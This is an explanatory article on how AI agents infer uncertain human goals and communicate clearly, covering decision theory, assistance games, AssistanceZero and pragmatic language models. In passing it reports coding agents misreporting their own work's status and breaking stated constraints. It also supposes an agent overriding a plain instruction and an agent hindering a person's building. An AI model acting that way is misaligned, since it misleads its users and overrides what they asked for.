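# How AI Agents Can Communicate Clearly with People Whose Goals Are Uncertain

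## What makes it hard to help and inform someone whose goal is unknown?

Human-agent communication is the exchange of information between a person and an AI system that acts on that person's behalf, which papers call the agent, the robot or the assistant. It is difficult because each side lacks information the other has. The agent seldom hears everything the person wants, and the person can rarely foresee what the agent will do with a request. Research on the problem draws on decision theory, linguistics and robotics, and much of it uses examples small enough to calculate by hand.

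One such case is a drinks machine run by an AI agent, with two unlabelled buttons. One button makes the agent brew tea and the other coffee. The agent has a record of which is which, but no information about which drink the person at the machine wants. She knows which drink she wants but not what the buttons do, so she presses the left one because it is nearer, and has an even chance of getting the wrong drink.

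The person knows which drink she wants, and the agent knows which button delivers which drink, so together they have all the information the task needs. But the agent can't learn her goal by watching her press an unlabelled button, because she would have pressed left whichever drink she wanted. If the agent can light up the words TEA and COFFEE on the buttons, she can choose between them, and her choice shows the agent what she wants. The agent therefore has to make its own behaviour understandable to her before it can infer her goal from what she does.

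### The two gaps outside the kitchen

Everyday requests can leave the goal open. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, includes examples such as "Write the summary", which does not specify what to summarize, for whom or at what length. The user, in turn, often cannot tell how the agent will do the task or, afterwards, what it did. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve challenges, of which three concern what the user must convey to the agent, five concern what the agent must convey to the user, and four apply to both. The aim is common ground, which here means practical agreement about the goal and how the agent intends to reach it, and does not imply that the agent understands things as a person does.

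Both gaps appear in logs of real work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions between software developers and programming agents, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. In 26.95% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning page-by-page navigation, and the agent built an endless scroll. In 22.58%, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, such as whether it had succeeded. These percentages are shares of episodes, so they don't measure how often sessions go wrong. An episode can also fall into both categories, and the count omits false reports that no developer caught. Better communication does not fix everything, since the most common failure, at 38.33%, was an agent breaking a constraint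 that the developer had stated outright.

Not knowing a person's goal is a more pressing problem now that a short request sets off a long run of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, while a typical session had only about four rounds of prompting and action. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An agent that guesses the goal wrong can therefore take many steps before anyone can object. Checking its work also takes a lot of reading, since each round produced 2,400 words of output on average.

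### Goals, beliefs and imperfect choices

In the panel example, a *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including what is in the cup, which buttons are lit, and how much water is left. A *goal* is a condition that the person wants to bring about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) represents a goal as the set of all states in which that condition holds. The goal "tea" is then the set of all states with tea in the cup, whatever else is happening in the room.

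That notion is yes-or-no, so a lukewarm cup counts as a full success unless the set excludes it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the user's intent in ordinary language and scores each outcome by how well it serves that intent, so a lukewarm cup can earn partial credit. With graded scores, an agent can sometimes do well without finding out exactly what the person wants, because one action may serve several intents acceptably.

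A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every state. The link between buttons and drinks is part of the agent's policy, which the person does not know. The *human model* is the agent's account of how a person would act under each goal they might have. It describes how tea-seekers and coffee-seekers behave, but not which of the two is at the machine. In Heitzig and Potham's version, people can respond to the agent's past actions but not to its policy itself, which they cannot observe.

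People also make mistakes, and a human model has to allow for them. A common choice is to treat the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that better actions are exponentially more probable. If V(a, g) is the value of action a to someone with goal g, the probability of choosing a is

P(a | g) = exp(β · V(a, g)) / Σ exp(β · V(a′, g)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfection. On the labelled panel, let the right button be worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With β = 2 a tea-seeker then presses TEA about 88% of the time and COFFEE the other 12%.

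The agent can use this model to infer the goal from the press. It starts with a *prior belief*, which assigns a probability to each goal before any relevant observation. After an observation, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the *posterior belief*. It multiplies each goal's prior by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three visitors in ten want tea, and someone presses TEA. The posterior for tea is 0.3 × 0.88 divided by (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12), or about 76%. On the unlabelled panel, both kinds of visitor are equally likely to press left, so the two factors cancel and the belief stays at 30%.

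*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another on average, in bits. For a goal g and a press b it is

I = Σ p(g, b) · log₂ [ p(g, b) / (p(g) · p(b)) ],

summed over all combinations. Let tea and coffee be equally likely, label the buttons, and let the person never slip. Only two combinations occur, each with probability one half, and each contributes ½ · log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = ½. The total is one bit, exactly enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Take the labels away and let her press at random: all four combinations have probability one quarter, every logarithm is zero, and the press carries no information at all. With labels and the error-prone visitor of β = 2, the figure is about 0.47 bits. Slips in one press out of eight cost more than half the information.

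### What counts as clear

Here, communication is clear when the receiver forms the belief or takes the action that the sender meant the signal to support, however the message is built. Research on human language supports including both beliefs and actions. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) proposes that rational speakers consider the two together, choosing words that produce beliefs likely to lead to good decisions. Jian (2026), in *Where Do You Mean?*, applies a similar standard to teams of robots with different abilities. In that system, evidence is relevant to a teammate only when it improves that teammate's predicted decision, so a message isn't relevant just because it is long or reduces uncertainty. (The system is still a design, with full-scale experiments under way.) Professional writers use much the same test. The International Plain Language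 Federation's *What is plain language?* defines a plain text as one whose intended readers can find what they need, understand it and use it.

A signal can be rich in information and still unclear. If the agent blinks a light above the left button whenever that button brews tea, with perfect reliability, anyone who knows the code gets one full bit of information. Our visitor doesn't know the code, so she can't tell what the light means. The word TEA works only because she can read it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats some common ground, such as a shared vocabulary, as a precondition of meaningful communication.

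Truth isn't enough either. A screen on the machine could read "This panel has two buttons", which is correct but doesn't help the visitor. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) states formally that when speaker and listener have different information, a true and well-formed message that is irrelevant to the goal leaves the listener's probabilities about the goal unchanged. A clear message can also be a lie. If the agent lights up TEA on the coffee button, the visitor forms exactly the belief that the label supports, and that belief is false. A definition of clarity by its effect on the listener therefore needs a separate requirement of honesty.

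Detail is also a poor substitute for knowing the person's goal. A full wiring diagram of the machine contains the answer, but most people would give up before finding it. Extra length can also mislead readers, because they take it as a sign of reliability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a language model's explanation and judged how likely its answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their judgments improved when the wording matched the model's own confidence. The models tested are now several generations old, but the finding is about how people read, which has changed less.

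Fluent replies can also be uninformative. The agent could say "Certainly! Your drink will be ready in a moment" whichever button she had pressed. *Flout at Your Own Risk* shows that a message that doesn't depend on what the speaker privately knows cannot influence a listener who reasons correctly about it. In practice, listeners may reason less carefully and mistake a smooth conversation for agreement. Jian points to earlier work in which dialogue between agents reduced conflicts between their actions but made them worse at the task.

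### Guess the goal, or widen the options

An agent that doesn't know a visitor's goal can try to find out. It forms a belief about her goal, updates that belief based on what she does and says, and acts on the result, perhaps after asking a question. This is the approach of assistance games, in which the person and the agent share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. The agent of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues takes this approach. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user means and asks a question when the answer is worth the trouble of asking.

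Heitzig and Potham propose an agent that neither knows nor forms beliefs about which goal a person has. It tries to make a wide range of possible goals easier to reach, so it needs some measure of human power, a number that goes up when people become more able to get whatever they might want. Lighting up the machine's labels is a simple example. Without the lit labels, someone who wants tea and someone who wants coffee each have a 50% chance of getting the right drink. With them, and with β = 2, each has an 88% chance, and the agent doesn't need to find out which of the two is at the machine.

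Whether guessing a visitor's goal works better than obeying labelled buttons depends on how accurate the guess would be. Obeying the buttons satisfies 88% of visitors, so it does better than brewing coffee for everyone if 70% of them want coffee, but worse if 95% do. A belief-forming agent can also use the labels, but in the 95% case, a press of TEA raises the probability that the visitor wants tea only from 5% to 28%. The press is still more likely to be a coffee drinker's slip, so an agent that acts on the likelier goal brews coffee despite a plain instruction, and is right 72% of the time. If slips are independent, a second press would raise the probability to 74%, and the agent would brew tea. An agent that always obeys the button is less accurate on average in this case, but it serves tea drinkers as reliably as coffee drinkers.

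Another reason Heitzig and Potham are cautious about inferred goals is that goals change and behaviour doesn't always reveal them. The same button press may come from a careful coffee drinker or a clumsy tea drinker, and the agent can tell them apart only if it already knows something about how clumsy people are. But their own approach also relies on a model of the human, as goal inference does, and on a list of possible goals. If cocoa is missing from the list, the agent has no reason to offer it. Possible goals can also conflict. If there is only enough water for one cup, an agent that knows the visitor wants tea can make it, while an agent with no belief about her goal has to hold the water back until she chooses.

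Heitzig and Potham suggest that an agent could also combine the two approaches. It would weight the possible goals by a belief that it updates as it goes, which would place it anywhere between a pure assistant and a pure provider of options. Their working hypothesis, though, is that the version with no guess is already enough to make an agent safe and useful. On the tea-and-coffee panel, that version gives the agent a reason to label the buttons clearly, because labels raise both visitors' chances of getting what they want. But printed words on two buttons are about the easiest case. It is harder to tell whether the same objective still favours clear signals when their meaning is uncertain, or when a false belief would leave people better able to reach their goals.

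## How can an agent work out a person's goal from what they do?

At the drinks machine, an agent inferring the person's goal had only one button press to go on. Most tasks take many actions, so the agent can revise its belief after each one, before the person has finished. Researchers call this Bayesian inverse planning because it works backward from actions to the goals that would have made them likely, whereas ordinary planning starts with a goal and looks for actions.

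### One step at a time

Suppose a visitor walks into a canteen with a drinks machine at one end (goal A) and a sandwich counter at the other (goal B). With each step, she moves towards one end or the other. A step towards A is worth 1 if she wants A and 0 if she wants B, and a step towards B is worth the reverse. In longer tasks, the value of an action also includes all the reward she could still expect after taking it. The agent starts with a probability of one half for each goal, then applies the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule, as it did with the labelled buttons. With β = 2, someone who wants A steps towards A with probability 0.88, and someone who wants B does so with probability 0.12. Unlike in the button example, the agent repeats the update after each step, using the posterior from one step as the prior for the next.

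One step towards A raises the agent's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.88. A second raises it to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98. The arithmetic is easier in odds, because each step towards A multiplies them by e², about 7.4, and each step back towards B divides them by the same number. Two steps towards A therefore take the odds from even to 7.4 to 1 and then to 55 to 1. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), a paper about animated characters whose motives viewers can read, models viewers in the same way. They start with equal belief in every hypothesis and update after each movement. The agent can also use instructions in this calculation if it has a model of what people with each goal would say.

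The agent has to work out what the person would do under every goal on its list. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the computation needed for exact inference therefore grows in proportion to the number of goals and the number of steps. The Boltzmann model also assumes that the person knows the best route and only makes occasional mistakes. Real people plan a little way ahead, reach dead ends and turn back. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models a person as a planner that searches briefly, acts, and then plans again. This method inferred goals accurately even from failed and backtracking attempts, and did better than versions of inverse reinforcement learning, an older family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour.

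### The assistance game

An agent that has inferred a goal still needs a reason to help with it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot can learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, but nobody wants a robot that wants coffee for itself. Their solution is to give the robot one fixed objective, which is to maximize the person's reward, and to leave it uncertain about what that reward is. This is the assistance game, which formally consists of

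- a set of states S;
- two sets of actions, A^H for the human and A^R for the robot;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which only the person sees the true one, θ;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players share;
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

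At every step both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The parameter θ can represent a single goal, such as "tea", or how much the person cares about each of several things.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. The person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the agent starts out thinking every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If the agent sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and a third, with an average of one sixth. It doesn't need to know θ exactly. Since it will learn nothing more before it acts, it does best by treating that average as the true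 value, which makes 90 staples worth 75 and the mixed batch worth 50. If the person makes one of each, the average is one half, so the agent makes the mixed batch, which is still worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth 45.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ. The agent can therefore forget the history as long as it keeps that belief up to date. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the update depends on the person's whole policy, not just on the action she took. Making two staples is evidence of a low θ only because she would have made something else if θ were high.

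### Why a hidden goal makes planning expensive

To turn the game into a working agent, designers usually start by assuming a fixed model of how the person behaves. The person then becomes part of the environment, and θ is the only thing the agent can't see. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard form of a planning problem in which some of the state is hidden. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a set of copies of the same world, one for each goal. The agent starts in one copy without knowing which, and each action the person takes is evidence about which copy it is in.

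An agent that knows the person's goal needs only one good action per state, but an agent that doesn't know it needs a good action for every belief it might hold about the goal. Those beliefs depend on the history of actions. If the agent and the person each have five possible actions, ten rounds can produce 25¹⁰ histories, or about 95 trillion. The agent must also consider what the person's next actions are likely to reveal, since waiting for more information may be better than acting now.

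Fern and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete even if the environment involves no chance. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and researchers know of no fast method for any of them. But the proof relies on an unusual person, who acts at random and reveals nothing about the goal until it is too late for the agent to use. Fern and colleagues also show that if the person is competent, accepts help whenever it is useful, and is never harmed by unhelpful help, then an agent that acts on its current belief without planning ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. The bound on its loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals.

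Exact methods have also become faster. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person has full information to reduce the computation needed to solve the game by an exponential factor. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a version in which the two sides play repeatedly and the person's preference can change from round to round. In the long run, their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm of her own, which users of a real assistant will not do.

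### AssistanceZero and the hidden house

Until recently, experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a person and an agent build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which makes over 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each incorrect block. The houses came from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

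Although there are many possible goals, houses have walls, roofs and symmetries, so an agent can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks. Even so, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns, failed. The basic version learned to build essentially nothing, because most guesses about blocks are wrong early in training and lose points, so doing nothing seems best. After much tuning, the best PPO agent built 7% of the house, but it was rewarded only for its own blocks. In an assistance game, the agent and the person share a reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could encourage an agent to stop the person from building.

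AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero has access to the rules and the score in those games, but AssistanceZero doesn't have access to the person's goal, so its network has to estimate it from the history of play. The network outputs a probability for each action the agent might take, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action.

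The search uses all four. It tries an action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried, draws a human response from the network's prediction, and works out the resulting state. It doesn't know the actual reward, so it averages the reward over the houses the network considers possible. It repeats these steps until it reaches a state it has not examined before, then uses the network's estimate of future reward from that state to update the values of the actions that led there. After 100 such simulations in training, the program favours the actions it tried most often. Training then moves the network's choice of action towards the result of the search, and its predictions towards the actual rewards, human actions and house. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so an additional penalty discourages sudden changes in the predicted house.

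A simulated person working alone completed 71% of a house in 200 building actions. Help from the AssistanceZero agent raised completion to 80% and cut the person's actions to 158, with the agent building 27% of the house. Switching off the agent's search after training made no difference, so the search helped mainly by training the network.

All this depends on how the person is simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Two were trained only to earn as much reward as possible, one of them by a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions, half of them with a human helper. The other three combined imitation with search. The two trained only for reward predicted real people's actions badly and built too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. The best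 imitator predicted actions well but built too slowly, finishing 41%. Imitation with search predicted almost as well and finished 75%. Agents trained with the two reward-only simulations also did worst when the researchers paired them with other simulated people, which is a reason to be cautious about the human model that most of the theory uses.

In the main test, the researchers used a simulated person of the last type and compared AssistanceZero with two agents built in ways similar to how companies build commercial assistants. The first, which could not see the blueprint, learned to predict what a builder would do next, much like a code-completion tool, and acted only when it was confident. The second started from the first and then learned to copy an expert human helper.

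| Agent | House completed | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Next-action predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copy of an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further stage of training used for many chat assistants, because it is hard to apply to a two-player game.

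Sixteen real people then built a house under four conditions, in varying order and without being told which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest on its own.

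This is good evidence that an agent can infer real people's goals from their actions alone, even when there are a vast number of possible goals. But the conditions were favourable, because the experimenters gave participants a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The researchers suggest extending the method to language models, with chat messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as the hidden parameter, but they have not tested this.

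### When behaviour fits more than one goal

If a water cooler (goal C) stands directly behind the drinks machine, every step towards the machine is also a step towards the cooler. An agent that starts with a probability of one third on each of the three goals will put A and C at just under 50% each after two steps, and twenty more steps along the same path will leave them equal. The agent can tell which of the two she wants only when she stops at the machine or walks past it.

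Some goals can't be told apart, however much behaviour the agent observes. Someone who wants a drink and someone who just enjoys pressing the button will behave the same way at a working machine. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this ambiguity for the three most common human models, including the Boltzmann one. They find that the ambiguity does no harm if the agent uses what it learned in the same environment, since rewards that the agent can't tell apart there lead to the same behaviour. This guarantee doesn't hold in a new environment. If the machine runs out of water, for example, only the person who wants a drink needs another machine.

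One remedy is to look for situations in which different goals call for different next actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers the person towards such situations while balancing the information it gains against progress on the task. This approach inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. In the canteen, a fork with the machine on one side and the cooler on the other would show which one the person wants in one or two steps. Asking the person might also work.

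Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that observing more choices cannot solve. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A visitor who walks to the drinks machine might want a drink and plan well. She might also want to avoid drinks but always choose the worst action for that goal, or she might want nothing and walk there out of habit. All three explanations fit everything she does, in every situation.

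Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an agent can't identify a person's goal by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior, because "wants nothing and just does this" is simpler than a realistic account of human wants and biases, and the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of their argument is less formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to measure it. They conclude that an agent needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observation alone.

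Every method in this section makes such an assumption. A Boltzmann model with β above zero rules out the perverse visitor from the start because it makes better actions more likely, which few people would dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Goal inference may still work, but the result means that more data can't make up for an agent's wrong assumptions about people.

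### When the human model is wrong

The canteen example shows how easily an agent can become overconfident. If the visitor is more erratic than the agent assumes, with a true β of 0.5, two steps towards A justify only a 73% belief that A is the goal, but the agent, using β = 2, reaches 98%. The agent also reaches 98% if its list of possible goals includes A and B but omits the cooler, whereas a complete list would give A just under 50%.

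Small errors elsewhere in the model can distort the inferred reward more. Someone who plans well might walk past a snack worth 1 to reach a meal 50 steps further on. If she discounts each step with γ = 0.99, the meal must be worth at least 1.65 to her, but with γ = 0.95 it must be worth at least 13. Skalse and Abate prove that with any of the three common human models, even a mild error about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

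People's mistakes also tend to be systematic. A visitor who misremembers where the machine is will walk steadily towards the sandwich counter. The Boltzmann model treats each wrong step as a separate slip, so it puts the chance of two in a row at about 1.4%, even though a single false memory explains them all. As *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges, the model can account only for deviations that aren't systematic. People also don't always know what they want. If someone tries each drink to find a favourite, an agent that reads her choices as preferences will misunderstand them. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study people who are still learning what they like, and find that those who do better alone don't necessarily do better with help. How well they do with help depends on how well their choices convey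 what they have just learned.

An agent can learn the human model from data, and AssistanceZero shows that this can work with only 18 recorded sessions. But the researchers had assigned the houses, so they knew the goal behind every recorded action. Outside the laboratory nobody has those labels, and an agent that tries to learn people's goals and their biases from the same behaviour faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Improving the human model still helps, even if it remains imperfect. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong human model caused large errors, which shrank as the model improved. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, and advise developers to check inferred rewards carefully before relying on them.

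An agent can also stay uncertain for longer. The simplest way is to assume a lower β, so that each action counts for less. With β = 0.5, the agent needs eight steps towards A to reach the 98% that it reached in two with β = 2. *MindZero* (2026), which tests agents that watch someone assemble coloured blocks and try to help, describes the same trade-off: late guesses leave little time to help, while early wrong ones incur large penalties. But more doubt isn't always better. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be, an intermediate setting worked best, because a robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and one that assumed perfection couldn't tell apart the many rewards that lead to the same best route.

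Reserving some belief for "none of the above" helps an agent detect behaviour that fits no listed goal, but not a missing goal that produces similar behaviour to a listed one. Suppose an agent gives 10% to an unlisted goal under which either step is equally likely, and splits the rest evenly between A and B. If the visitor wanders two steps one way and two steps back, the agent's belief in the unlisted goal rises to 39%, which suggests that its list is missing something. But if she is walking to the unlisted cooler, two steps towards the machine lower that belief to about 7% and raise A to 92%.

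*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* lets the list of possible goals grow. Its method proposes new goals based on the person's actions, then tests them with the usual Bayesian update. In a game where players stack lettered blocks to spell words, the method proposes "pink" when a player places "i" on "n". Designers don't have to list every goal in advance, but the method still can't infer a goal it never proposes.

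Sometimes the agent can act well without knowing exactly what the person's goal is. In the Minecraft game, it needs to know very little about the house to dig out the foundation, so it can start digging while it is still unsure of almost everything else. The final decorations require specific information, and the agent loses points if it guesses wrong.

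## What changes when each side reasons about how the other will interpret it?

The visitor in the canteen walked as she would have if nobody had been watching, and the agent interpreted her steps on that assumption. But people who know that someone is trying to understand them often choose words and actions that are easier to interpret. The other side can then use pragmatic inference, which means asking why they chose one signal over the alternatives.

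### Two blue cups

Suppose there are two blue cups next to the drinks machine, and one has a lid. The visitor can ask for a cup with one word, either "blue" or "lid". If she says "blue", which fits both cups, most listeners would hand her the one without a lid, because someone who wanted the lidded cup would probably have said "lid".

Frank and Goodman turned this reasoning into a calculation in 2012, the rational speech acts model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its three layers:

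- The *literal listener* knows only what the words mean. After hearing a word u, it rules out every object s that u doesn't describe: P_lit(s | u) ∝ P(s) · [1 if u is true of s, otherwise 0].
- The *speaker* prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object, and that take little effort: P_speak(u | s) ∝ exp(α · (log P_lit(s | u) − C(u))). Here C(u) is the cost of saying u, and α sets how reliably she picks the best word, as β does for actions.
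- The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to the speaker: P_prag(s | u) ∝ P(s) · P_speak(u | s).

Suppose both cups are equally likely, neither word carries a penalty, and α = 1. After "blue", the literal listener gives each cup a probability of 1/2. After "lid", he is certain of the lidded cup. A speaker who wants the plain cup can only say "blue". A speaker who wants the lidded cup gives "lid" a weight of 1 and "blue" a weight of 1/2, so she says "blue" one time in three. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the plain cup a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

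The answer depends on what the listener assumes about the speaker and on prior beliefs about what visitors want. With α = 4, the plain cup's probability rises to 94%. If instead the effort of saying "lid" halves that word's weight, the probability falls to 2/3. If nine visitors in ten want a lid, "blue" raises the plain cup's probability from 10% to only 25%, so the listener should still reach for the lidded one.

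The layers can continue, with a speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener, a listener who anticipates that speaker, and so on. But the speaker's formula compares each message with every alternative, and *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) points out that the set of possible messages is infinite in many uses of natural language.

### Interpreting an instruction as part of a plan

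*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that instructions summarize plans. Its agent, CLIPS, models a person who chooses a joint plan for herself and the agent in a Boltzmann-rational way, given her goal, and then carries out her own part. At any step she may also speak. To do so, she looks a few steps ahead in the plan, picks a few of its important actions at random, and puts them into words.

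CLIPS uses this model to infer the person's goal from her actions and words. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely her actions would be under the joint plan, and a language model estimates how likely her words would be. It multiplies the two likelihoods to update its belief, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible. It doesn't treat its own actions as evidence, because an agent that had been standing still might then conclude that her goal required no help.

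The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid world where a person wants one of four gems. The gems are often behind locked doors, which open with keys of the same colour. In one problem, she asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS works out which one she needs from where she has been heading. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. The comparison included a literal reader, which interprets the instruction without considering the person's goal or earlier actions and carries it out with as little effort as possible. A hundred people also judged the problems, and each problem received 50 answers.

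| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Length of plan relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal reader | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

No method could reach a probability of 1, because some problems don't contain enough information to determine the goal. The results were similar on 25 household tasks, where the literal reader's plans were 48% longer than those of CLIPS. In one task, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the agent has to infer that she wants three of each. GPT-4V's scores don't indicate what current models can do.

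CLIPS checks every goal on a short list, and simulated people completed the tasks with it. Its model of speech is also simpler than the one in the cup example, because the modelled person doesn't avoid an ambiguous phrase when a clearer one is available. CLIPS therefore infers nothing from what she could have said instead.

Later work has removed the fixed list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose goals as a person cooks and to score how well each fits her actions and stated preferences. In 967 simulated meals, the robot's top guess was right 57.5% of the time without asking questions, hardly better than a method that used only dialogue (56.7%). But the robot took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal, while the methods it was compared with took between 11 and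 14. It considers several plausible goals when choosing an action, so it can often help even when its top guess is wrong. Tomcat, another successor, drops the Bayesian calculation and prompts a language model to reason about the instruction. According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), it matched human participants on a test designed for the purpose.

### Acting in order to teach

People can choose actions, as well as words, for what they will convey. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the drinks machine, and one of them also leads to the water cooler. A visitor who wants the machine and isn't thinking about observers takes either route half the time. One who wants to be understood favours the route that only leads to the machine. This is *pedagogic* behaviour, in which a person acts so as to teach the goal. (When a robot moves this way for a human observer, roboticists call it legible motion.)

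Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, whose experiments date from 2016, model it with almost the same formula as the speaker's. If j is a course of action and g the goal, then

P_show(j | g) ∝ P_observe(g | j)^α,

where P_observe is the belief of an observer who assumes that the person is simply doing the task. If the machine and cooler are equally likely, this observer gives the machine a probability of 1/3 after seeing the shared route and 1 after seeing the other. With α = 1, a visitor who is showing her goal therefore takes the unambiguous route three times in four.

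Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this by asking some participants to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where it was. Reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway, but those who were showing still took the more informative path in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. In a second experiment, the floor had three colours of tile, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant points. People only doing the task walked efficiently to the end. Those who were showing took detours over the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard learning algorithm, which assumed everyone was just doing the task, still learned the rewards better from the people who were showing.

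In the first experiment, the model predicted no difference between showing and doing for one goal, but people who were showing sometimes swerved on the way to it.

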